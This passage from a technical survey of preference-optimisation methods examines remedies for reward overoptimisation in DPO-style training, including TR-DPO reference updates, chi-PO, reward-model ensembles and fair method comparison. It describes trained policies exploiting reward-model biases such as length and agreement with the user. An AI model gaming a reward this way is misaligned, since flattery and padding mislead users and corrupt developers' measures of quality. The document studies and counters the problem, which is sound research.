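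Sharing parts between the reward models reduces the compute they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains several output heads on one shared network, which worked as well as a full ensemble in initial online experiments. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings on pretraining, though, reward models that share a network probably also have more errors in common.

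The harder requirement is knowing what the bias is. The summarisation ensemble worked because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and could measure it in every pair. They also needed enough pairs that went against the bias. In the set where the longer summary won 20% of the time, it won in only 6,000 pairs, so the subset with an 80% rate could contain at most 7,500 pairs, a quarter of the data. If only 5% of pairs went against the bias, even a balanced subset could contain at most a tenth of the data.

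Varying only one bias across the reward models may also leave the policy free to exploit others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards another, and cites evidence that a policy trained to exploit either length or agreement with the user becomes worse on both. A developer whose reward models differ mainly in length bias should therefore also have a trusted judge check samples from the trained policy for flattery and unwarranted confidence. The paper adds that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information.

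## Updating the reference model during training

Early stopping, the SFT term, chi-PO and distillation all measure drift from a fixed model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski and colleagues introduce TR-DPO (trust region DPO), which instead updates the reference model during training so that it follows the policy. Trust-region methods in optimisation look for an improvement within a small region around the current solution, then move the region and repeat. TR-DPO similarly limits how far the policy moves between updates of the reference model, but not how far it moves in total.

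### Blending and copying

TR-DPO keeps DPO's loss and adds one of two update rules. The soft update blends the policy's weights θ into the reference model's weights after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives plain DPO. The hard update keeps the reference model fixed for τ steps, then replaces it with a copy of the policy. Both rules also work with IPO and with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related loss that scores each response separately instead of in pairs.

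Even when α is as small as 0.1, the reference model stays close behind the policy in a run of a thousand steps. After many steps, the reference model is a weighted average of past policies, and the average age of those policies is (1 − α)/α steps. That is nine steps when α is 0.1 and two-thirds of a step when α is 0.6.

### The argument from curvature

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their rationale on the curvature of the DPO loss. For a pair with implicit reward gap Δ, the matrix of second derivatives is

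$$\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla^2_\theta \Delta + \sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta\, (\nabla_\theta \Delta)^{\top}$$

Both terms shrink as the gap grows:

| Implicit reward gap | σ(−Δ) | σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

One hypothesis is that training may begin by lowering the probability of responses in the data, and that the loss then flattens, making this hard to reverse. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every gap between the two to zero and restores the loss's curvature.

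The argument has a weakness, because the gradient also contains the factor σ(−Δ). Where the loss is flat, the pair barely changes the policy, which slows any further fall in log-probability as much as it slows a recovery. A reset makes the updates large again. In the earlier displacement example with nearly parallel gradients, those updates lower both log-probabilities, so the fall would resume.

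By the same reasoning, a smaller beta should also help. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that lowering beta keeps σ(−Δ) closer to one half, yet plain DPO lost quality at small betas in their experiments. The argument also doesn't fit IPO well, because IPO gained from updating the reference model even though, as they acknowledge, one of the two curvature terms in its squared loss doesn't inherently shrink.

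They tested the hypothesis on a tiny recurrent network that chooses among nine action sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair for 200 epochs, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Plain DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair. When the reference model was updated during training (α = 0.6 or τ = 8), the chosen sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. KTO didn't move probability outside the pair, with or without updates. This is evidence that updating the reference model can prevent the shift, but an experiment with one correctly labelled pair can't test what happens when the learned reward is wrong.

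### What repeated copying does in the ideal case

Suppose each round of training between copies fits the same learned reward r exactly. The first round gives the familiar DPO solution, π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). After the copy, π₁ is the reference model, and the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds,

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(K\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

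K rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, have exactly the same solution as one round with beta divided by K. Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.033. If one response has one unit more reward than another, its probability relative to the other then grows by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, instead of e^10, or about 22,000.

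Three rounds of training on the same labels, with the reference model updated between rounds, count those labels three times. A pair whose labels support a reward gap of 1, or 73% agreement among annotators, ends with a gap of 3 measured against the original model, as though 95% had agreed. If beta changes between rounds, the reciprocals add to give the equivalent single beta: 1/β_total = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + … + 1/β_K.

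In the four-response example, three rounds on the wrong learned reward at a beta of 0.1 give the bad response more than 99.999% of the probability. A cautious beta of 1 only postpones this:

| Rounds at beta = 1 | Equivalent beta | Decent | Bad | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.170 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.537 | 0.397 | 0.276 |
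| 10 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.032 |

In this ideal case, updating the reference model only loosens the restraint. It moves the policy through the same sequence of distributions as lowering beta in plain DPO, so it can't reach a better distribution than lowering beta can.

The soft update removes the point where DPO would stop widening the gap Δ when labels are plentiful. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response, DPO's net push on the gap is proportional to 0.73 − σ(Δ), which reaches zero when Δ is about 1. A reference model that stays just behind the policy keeps Δ near zero, so this expression stays near 0.23 throughout training.

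### When rounds end before the optimum

Real rounds end long before they reach an optimum, so updating the reference could still help through the path that training takes. But stopping early doesn't make updating more cautious. Under the earlier approximation for a separable pair, Δ + e^Δ = 1 + κt, a plain DPO run that reaches a gap of 3 would reach about 1.9 in a third of the steps. Three rounds of that length, with the reference updated between them, would reach a total gap of about 5.6, and plain DPO would need about 12 times as many steps to get that far.

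Updating the reference model changes the relative weight of pairs in the gradient. Late in a plain DPO run, a pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05, while a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly, with a gap of −1, has a weight of 0.73, so the hard cases dominate. After the policy is copied into the reference model, both pairs have a weight of 0.5, and training again follows whatever most pairs have in common.

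This could help if many of the hard cases are mislabelled, because plain DPO would spend the end of the run forcing the policy to fit them. It could hurt if their labels are right. Copying also raises the weight again on pairs where the original reference model strongly favoured the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO reduces the weight of these pairs too soon. Either effect could explain a benefit, but the TR-DPO experiments don't separate them.

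### Dialogue and summarisation with Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters for one epoch on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on the TL;DR summaries. On 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model trained with an updated reference to one trained by the same method with a fixed reference. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, with α at 0.6 for blending and τ at 512 for copying.

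| Method | Size | Dialogue, blending | Dialogue, copying | Summaries, blending | Summaries, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| DPO | 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| DPO | 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| IPO | 2.8B | +8.8 | +13.2 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| IPO | 6.9B | +1.2 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| IPO | 12B | −1.6 | −0.4 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| KTO | 2.8B | +3.0 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
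| KTO | 6.9B | −0.4 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| KTO | 12B | +3.4 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

The standard error of each margin is about 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The 2.8B results for DPO are also somewhat inflated, because α = 0.6 and τ = 512 were the only settings of the 13 tested that passed a significance test on both data sets at that size. At the two larger sizes, blending was ahead in 5 of 12 comparisons and copying in 9 of 12.

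Copying is also unlikely to explain the summarisation gains of 8.4, 14.3 and 15.0 points that the paper highlights for the 6.9B model. With 73,396 pairs and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 573 steps, so the interval of 512 steps used in these runs allows only one copy, about 61 steps before the end. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, as the listed settings suggest, those last steps account for about 1.4% of the learning rate summed over the run. So little training after the copy could hardly change the summaries that much. Variation between runs, or a difference in the settings, seems a likelier explanation.

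### Chat models and the copying interval

The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback prompts. In the Base setting, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves and used the responses already in the data set. In the Instruct setting, they started from Meta's chat model, sampled eight responses per prompt from it, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. They used α = 0.8 and τ = 32. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

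| Method | Base: plain | Base: blending | Base: copying | Instruct: plain | Instruct: blending | Instruct: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, DPO's Base score rose from 15.9 to 21.3 with blending and to 20.2 with copying. Its Instruct score rose from 32.6 to 34.7 with blending but did not improve with copying. The scores for the plain methods come from another group's runs with the same set-up, so small differences in software may have contributed to these differences in score.

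IPO's large gain in the Base setting fits the ideal-case calculation. Plain IPO pulls every gap towards 1, but each time the policy is copied into the reference model, the starting point moves, so K complete rounds pull the total gap towards K. Updating the reference model therefore removes the limit that makes IPO more conservative than DPO.

The best copying interval was very different for Llama and Pythia. One epoch is about 478 steps for Llama and 1,256 for Pythia on the dialogue data, which gives these numbers of rounds:

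| Steps between copies | Pythia 2.8B: rounds | Pythia 2.8B: wins minus losses against DPO | Llama 3 8B Base: rounds | Llama 3 8B Base: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18.2 |
| 1,024 | 2 | +8.2 | – | – |
| 512 | 3 | +7.6 | – | – |
| 256 | 5 | +6.0 | 2 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 10 | −0.2 | 4 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 20 | −21.4 | 8 | 24.3 |
| 32 | – | – | 15 | 27.7 |
| 16 | – | – | 30 | 26.4 |

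(For an interval of 512, the paper reports a margin of +7.6 here and +3.0 in its main comparison, which gives an idea of the noise.)

This pattern makes sense if more rounds act like a smaller beta. The plain Llama run would have been too tightly restrained, and Pythia would soon have passed its best point. But a smaller beta probably wouldn't explain all of Llama's 9.5-point gain, since Liu and colleagues gained only about 2 points with Mistral by tuning beta in plain DPO.

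Some update settings worked badly. With τ at 64, Pythia trained with KTO and reference updates lost 88% of comparisons with plain KTO. Intervals shorter than 16 steps and an α of 0.9 made both training and generation unstable.

The gains in chat quality did not carry over to other abilities. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Base model averaged 71.2 with plain DPO, 71.1 with blending and 71.3 with copying. Its score on the GSM8K questions fell from 78.0 with plain DPO to 74.2 with blending and 72.0 with copying.

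### Quality at equal KL

Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the original model is a better test of whether updating the reference curbs overoptimisation than comparing them at the same beta. At the same beta, a run that updates the reference may beat plain DPO only because it moved further in a useful direction. If updating only lowered the effective beta, both methods would lie on the same curve of quality against KL.

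Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test with Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data, varying beta for each method. GPT-4 graded answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, the plain and updated methods scored about the same. As KL grew, the plain methods' scores fell first, while the updated methods' scores peaked higher and at a larger KL. This held for DPO, IPO and KTO.

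DPO reached the same KL divergence with a beta of 0.01 as TR-DPO did with a beta of 0.03. An interval of 512 gives three rounds on this data set, so the ideal-case formula predicts this factor of three. The agreement may be partly luck, because blending needed about the same beta and the rounds did not reach their optima.

At these matched settings, where the two methods' policies had similar KL from the original model, TR-DPO gave both the chosen and the rejected responses a higher probability than DPO did. Its answers were also generally shorter, except with blending at a beta of 0.01, which produced repeated words.

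This is the best evidence for TR-DPO, because the ideal-case calculation can't explain it. Something in the training path must have led to better policies at the same distance. But the evidence comes from one small model, one data set and one judge, and the researchers chose α and τ partly by their scores on the same kind of grading. The result supports the claim that updating can delay overoptimisation, but not the use of updating as a restraint, since at a given beta it lets the policy drift further. A developer who adds updates should therefore run plain DPO with beta divided by the number of rounds, and compare the two at equal KL.

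### Errors carried into later rounds

Copying the policy into the reference model makes whatever the policy has learned, right or wrong, the new starting point. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that errors from noisy labels then accumulate. Suppose a policy has learned one mislabelled pair to a gap of 2. In plain DPO, the pair's weight would have fallen to 0.12. Copying resets the gap to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the same wrong label pushes the policy further.

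Their evidence comes from iterative DPO, which is not strictly offline. They ran three rounds with Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the current policy wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the researchers flipped a set share of the labels at random. The previous policy served as the next reference model. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the SFT model's answers, giving these win rates in percent:

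| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, previous policy | Round 3, previous policy | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The row for 10% flipped labels is the most informative. Without flipped labels, the third round still helps, but with 10% flipped it lowers the win rate by 1.8 points. That drop alone is within the noise for 1,000 test prompts, but the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, as did the average score from the reward model. The 70% row is weak evidence about accumulated noise, because most of its labels are flipped and training on them should make the model worse every round.

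Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels weakens the average preference but doesn't reverse it. With 10% flipped, a true reward gap of 1 looks like a gap of 0.78. The decline more likely comes from fitting individual wrong labels. This problem could be worse in offline training, because a fixed data set repeats the same wrong labels, while new data in each round let some of the errors cancel.

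Fu and Xue propose building each new reference model as a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. A small preference-training step learns how much each policy contributes, with a bonus for spreading the contributions out. With 10% of labels flipped, the learned average reached 68.4% in the third round, compared with 63.7% for equal contributions.

Merging also restores some of the restraint that copying removes. If averaging weights averaged log-probabilities, and the merge included the starting model, three rounds with equal contributions would shift the policy by 1.83r/β from the original model instead of 3r/β. This may explain why merging helped even with no flipped labels. Increasing β would be an easier way to get the same restraint, and the comparison doesn't rule it out.

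They also tested two simpler methods with 10% of labels flipped. Stepwise DPO (sDPO) splits a data set into parts and copies the policy into the reference model between parts, so it uses each label only once. It scored 61.8%. Robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels, scored 65.9%, better than any round of ordinary iterative DPO. If noisy labels are the main concern, correcting the loss addresses them more directly than changing the reference model.

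### Starting with a stronger reference model

A developer can also choose a stronger reference model before training and keep it fixed. Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral and Tulu 2 models on UltraFeedback with two such reference models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (which scores 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.4).

| Model in training | Score before DPO | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
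|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

These scores are for the best beta in each combination. A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the policy, as with Tulu 2 and Llama 3, which are both Llama models. With Mistral Instruct as its reference, Tulu 2 ended below its starting score, and it degenerated at every beta of 0.1 or less. The policy and reference model don't have to share a tokenizer, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

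With a suitable stronger reference model, the best beta was 1.0, about 50 to 100 times the best value when the model's own SFT version was the reference. At a large beta, the policy can fit the labels with only a small shift from the reference model's odds between the two responses, so it mostly learns to reproduce those odds, much as in distillation. Consistent with this, Mistral came close to its stronger reference model's score but did not exceed it.

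Liu and colleagues came close to testing repeated copying directly. They used the Mistral policy they had trained at a beta of 0.01 as the new reference model and trained the original SFT model again on the same data. The rule for adding reciprocals gives the equivalent beta for the two stages combined.

| Beta in second stage | Equivalent single beta | Two-stage score | Plain DPO near that beta |
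|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 15.1 | 12.4 |

With a second-stage beta of 1, the result matches a single stage at 0.01 within noise, as the calculation predicts. With 0.01 in both stages, the policy should have done as badly as plain DPO at 0.005, but it scored 2.7 points higher. This agrees with the equal-KL results for TR-DPO, though the gain over the best single stage was only about half a point.

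### Several reference models at once

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, penalise drift from several fixed models. They replace π_ref in the DPO loss with a harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, in which α_k is the weight of model k and the weights sum to one:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

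A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value being averaged. If two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the combined value is about 0.2%. A response therefore gets a low combined value if any model gives it a very low probability.

The problem has an exact solution, but they consider finding one too difficult and use this formula as an approximation. A weighted sum of KL penalties is linear in the log-probabilities of the reference models, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β) times the weighted geometric mean of those models. That mean would be 1% in this case. The normalising constant cancels within a pair as usual, so a developer only has to average the reference models' log-probabilities.

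Reference models that differ greatly from the policy can destabilise training, so Le and colleagues clip their log-probabilities to a range around those of the starting model. The method also gives more weight to reference models that separate the two responses more sharply, even if they assign the higher probability to the rejected one. On three small data sets, it ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, with 61.3% accuracy against 54.8% on one of them. It also beat DPO by an average of 1.2% on general language benchmarks. Neither result shows whether using several reference models reduces overoptimisation.

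### What a moving reference model costs

With a fixed reference model, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for every pair before training and then remove the model from memory. TR-DPO has to keep the model loaded, although a developer who copies only at long intervals could recompute the log-probabilities after each copy. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 4.0% more training time with blending and 2.9% more with copying than with plain DPO. For KTO, the increases were 7.4% with blending and 3.7% with copying.

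Tuning the updates probably takes more compute than running them. The developer has to choose between blending and copying, then set α or τ together with beta. An interval that works well on one data set may be useless on another. Copying every 512 steps gives three rounds on the dialogue data, but a 478-step run on UltraFeedback ends before the first copy.

Updating the reference model also makes the training log harder to interpret. Each time the developer copies the policy into the reference model, the implicit rewards reset to zero, so a small gap between the two models may mean that the policy has barely moved or that the reference model has moved with it. The developer should keep the original model and measure the policy's KL divergence from it on sampled responses.

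Updating also weakens guarantees that depend on a fixed reference model. Chi-PO with R/β at 10 limits any response to 11 times its reference probability. If the policy is copied into the reference model between rounds, after three rounds a response can reach 11³, or 1,331, times its original probability. The data cover a policy that has moved this far much less well, and copying adds no information about the responses it now favours.

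## Comparing the methods fairly and choosing one

At the same beta, a run that updates its reference model drifts further from the starting model than plain DPO does, so a comparison at equal beta can't show whether one method is better or just regularises less. The other methods have the same problem because beta has a different effect in each loss. For example, Chi-PO starts out like DPO with beta doubled, because z + log z changes twice as fast as log z when z, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, is near 1.

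### How equal beta can reverse a ranking

The figures in this example are invented. Method A's models have higher win rates against the reference model than method B's at every KL divergence from it, but the same beta restrains the policy twice as strongly in B.

| Beta | A: KL | A: win rate | B: KL | B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 58.4% | 4 | 53.8% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 60.0% | 9 | 55.0% |
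| 0.1 | 64 | 56.4% | 25 | 56.0% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50.0% | 64 | 53.8% |

At a shared beta of 0.05, B wins by 3.8 points. With each method at its own best beta, A wins by 4 points. A also wins by 3.4 points at a KL of 9, by 4.0 at 25 and by 2.6 at 64. Researchers who tested only a beta of 0.05 would recommend B, the worse method.

In practice, the best beta differs between methods by much more than a factor of two. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned beta and the learning rate separately for eight preference losses. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the best beta was 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO (which has no reference model) and 0.0003 for two other methods. DPO's best beta ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across models and tasks. On summarisation, tuning beta raised the win rate of one method, ASFT,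 by 43.4 points, and the tuned methods ended within 6 points of one another.

### Designing the comparison

Every method should get the same number of trial runs, even if some have more settings to tune. Suppose each run's measured win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and all settings are equally good. The best of 12 runs will look about 0.9 points better than the best of four, just by luck. Rerunning each method's winning setting with new seeds and scoring it on new prompts removes this advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run.

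Tuned settings can differ widely between papers, so copying them is a poor substitute for a search. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) searched the settings of every baseline and chose a penalty strength of 5 for DPO-Positive. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also tuned the penalty strength, and used 50 in its main comparison. Many papers still copy settings, including *GAW-PO* (2026), which runs three seeds per method but takes most baseline settings from the original papers. *ConfPO* (2025) retrains one baseline and uses public checkpoints for the others, so differences in software or hardware could affect the ranking.

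A proper search takes a lot of compute. Each training run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. At that rate, 12 runs each for plain DPO and five remedies would take 72 to 144 GPU-days. Short runs can narrow the settings within one method, but they shouldn't be used to rule out a method, because some methods reach their best quality later than others.

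A developer deciding which model to release should compare each method's best checkpoint. The equal-KL comparison described for TR-DPO instead tests whether a method achieves higher quality for the same amount of drift.

The KL estimate from the policy's samples is less noisy if the developer averages the following quantity, with z = π_θ/π_ref, instead of log z alone:

$$\log z + \frac{1}{z} - 1$$

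The average of 1/z over the policy's responses is 1, so the extra terms cancel on average. Some published formulas use z instead of 1/z, which would add the coverage coefficient minus one to the estimate.

Two policies with the same KL can carry different risks, because KL rises only slowly as a policy's favoured responses become rarer under the reference model. KL also adds up over tokens, so a method that produces longer answers can have a higher KL with the same change per token. It helps to record KL per token and average answer length as well.

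Plotting every checkpoint shows whether a method has a higher peak or only a slower decline. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) does this for DPO and a new method over five epochs, at several betas and four model sizes. It plots the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate against average accuracy on general language tests, which also shows how much general ability each method loses in exchange for better chat scores.

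Both training seeds and test prompts add noise. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 1.2 points. Adding seeds doesn't reduce the error from using few prompts, but comparing methods on the same prompts cancels part of that error.

As before, the judge must not have labelled the training pairs. Many judges prefer long answers, so a developer should use a length-corrected score or compare only answers of similar length. The developer can use a few hundred human judgments to check whether the automatic judge ranks the methods correctly.

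### What side-by-side tests have found

Most papers that propose a remedy compare it only with DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), for example, tests a new loss against DPO on likelihood displacement, summary quality and chat benchmarks, but not against an SFT term or chi-PO.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, did compare several remedies. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with plain DPO, DPO plus an SFT term, chi-PO and DPO with a length penalty. They also tested their own method, IS-DPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, the product of the ratios π_θ/π_ref for the two responses. The weight makes pairs from the reference model stand in for pairs from the current policy, and a cap keeps a few pairs from dominating. (Their printed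 formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would set a floor instead of a cap.)

The weight also slows training on pairs whose responses have become unlikely. In the worked pair of summaries, the policy that raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one gives the pair a weight of 0.14. For the policy that lowered both, to −47 and −55, the weight is about two billionths, so the pair has almost no further effect. Such a small weight can stop displacement from getting worse but can't reverse it. The theoretical argument assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, but the data sets contain responses from other sources.

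One summarisation test compared IS-DPO with existing remedies, using an 8B reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. Training ran for two epochs with three seeds, at betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.01, chi-PO was the only existing remedy that avoided overoptimisation. The others peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO also avoided the decline and stayed at a much lower KL.

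At a beta of 0.05, with one epoch of training on dialogue or chat data, the results were different:

| Method | Anthropic dialogues: reward model | Anthropic dialogues: GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with SFT term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| Chi-PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
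| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Plain DPO matched or beat the SFT term on every measure, and beat chi-PO on all but AlpacaEval 2. This beta was probably high enough, and the run short enough, that extra regularisation mostly limited the policy's improvement. Nguyen and colleagues gave every method the same betas and learning rate, so chi-PO and the SFT term might have done better with a smaller beta. The AlpacaEval 2 differences are also small relative to each score's standard error of nearly one point.

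The choice of judge can change which method appears better. On the same dialogues, the length penalty beat DPO by 2 points when scored by the reward model but lost by 13 when scored by GPT-4o mini.

Barla and colleagues found that chi-PO beat DPO plus an SFT term on UltraFeedback by 1.0 point with Llama 3 8B, which is within the noise, and by 10.4 points with Mistral 7B. Other models had written the responses, so the large lead with Mistral doesn't confirm chi-PO's theory.

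The evidence on SFT terms is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that adding one to DPO further improved results from Alpaca-7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the opposite with ORPO, a method that adds a preference loss to a supervised one. Starting from an SFT model, ORPO scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with the supervised loss and 24.1 without it. For ASFT, the scores were 11.4 and 16.4. But both methods give the supervised loss full weight, and the SFT stage had already trained the model on the same chosen responses. The result is therefore evidence against heavy imitation, but not against the much smaller weights in DPO recipes.

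After tuning, Gorbatovski and colleagues found few clear differences between individual methods. Most methods won over 90% of comparisons on summarisation, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so that task barely distinguishes them. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, losses based on the gap between two responses scored 19.0 to 21.5, and losses that score each response separately scored 13.5 to 17.3. DPO was in the higher-scoring group, at 19.0, and its confidence interval overlapped the best method's. Maths tests, which need no judge, showed the same split between the two groups with a 14B model but not a 7B model.

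Although some of these researchers had developed TR-DPO, they left it out, along with chi-PO and reward-model ensembles. No published study appears to tune all five remedies on the same data, or to compare TR-DPO directly with chi-PO or reward model distillation. A developer choosing between those methods has to run the comparison.

### What released models and training libraries use

Reports on released models show which remedies developers have found practical, but they rarely isolate the effect of one part of the training recipe. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a likelihood term on the chosen responses with a coefficient of 0.2. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the loss, because when tokens appear in both responses, the model is trained to make them both more and less likely.

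Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes adding an SFT loss to DPO after the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Nvidia then used a second loss that fits the implicit reward gap to a reward model's score gap, similar to reward model distillation.

The Allen Institute for AI trained *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) with length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For a 200-token response, Tulu 3's beta of 5 has the same effect as 0.025 in ordinary DPO, a quarter of Llama 3's 0.1. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses, so Chi-PO's guarantee would not apply to these pairs.

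Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, offered several remedies in its 2025 releases, including an SFT term, label smoothing (as in cDPO), IPO and an updated reference model. Chi-PO and distillation from stored reward scores required custom code. The default reference-model update blended in 60% of the policy's weights every 512 steps, so it had no effect in runs shorter than that.

The name RPO can refer to at least three methods. Liu and colleagues use it for regularized preference optimization, and Nvidia uses it for reward-aware preference optimization. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* uses it for the length-normalised method of Pang and colleagues. A developer should check the formula in the code before copying a coefficient.

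### Costs and guarantees

| Method | Code change | Extra models and memory | Added settings | Failure addressed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | None | Reference model only | Beta | None beyond the KL penalty | All-policy |
| Early stopping | Save and sample checkpoints | Judge after training | Checkpoint | Late decline from any cause | None |
| SFT term | One more loss term | None | λ | Falling chosen log-probability | Single-policy, with a convex reward class |
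| Chi-PO | Different function of the ratio, with clipping | None | Clip range, often α and γ | Poor coverage | Single-policy, if the reference model wrote the pairs |
| Distillation from one reward model | Squared loss on stored scores | Reward model before training | Weight of any forward-KL penalty | Infinite reward gaps | Robustness to nearby reward functions, with a forward-KL penalty |
| Distillation from several reward models | As above, with the best match per batch | Several reward models before training | Ensemble members and penalty weight | Infinite gaps and some reward errors | None for a finite list of models |
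| TR-DPO | Update the reference weights | Reference model must stay available | α or τ | Flattening of the loss | None |

Barla and colleagues work out how the two single-policy guarantees scale with the coverage coefficient C when prompts and responses are finite in number and the developer doesn't know C. The number of preference pairs sufficient for the guarantee grows with C² for chi-PO and C⁴ for the SFT term, so a tenfold increase in C multiplies it by 100 for chi-PO and 10,000 for the SFT term. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the SFT term needs more data than chi-PO.

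### From symptom to remedy

The first step is to train plain DPO at several betas and have a trusted judge compare the checkpoints. If quality is still rising at the end of the best run, the problem is too little training or too strong a restraint, and no remedy for overoptimisation is needed yet. If quality falls, the pattern in the log can help in choosing what to try next.

| What the developer sees | Try first | If that isn't enough |
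|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises and reward gaps keep growing | An earlier checkpoint | Label smoothing, then distillation |
| Chosen log-probability falls and sampled answers get worse | A small SFT term on good chosen responses | DPO-Positive, or removing near-identical pairs |
| Held-out loss is steady, but KL on samples rises and judged quality falls | A larger beta | Chi-PO if the reference model wrote the pairs, otherwise new pairs |
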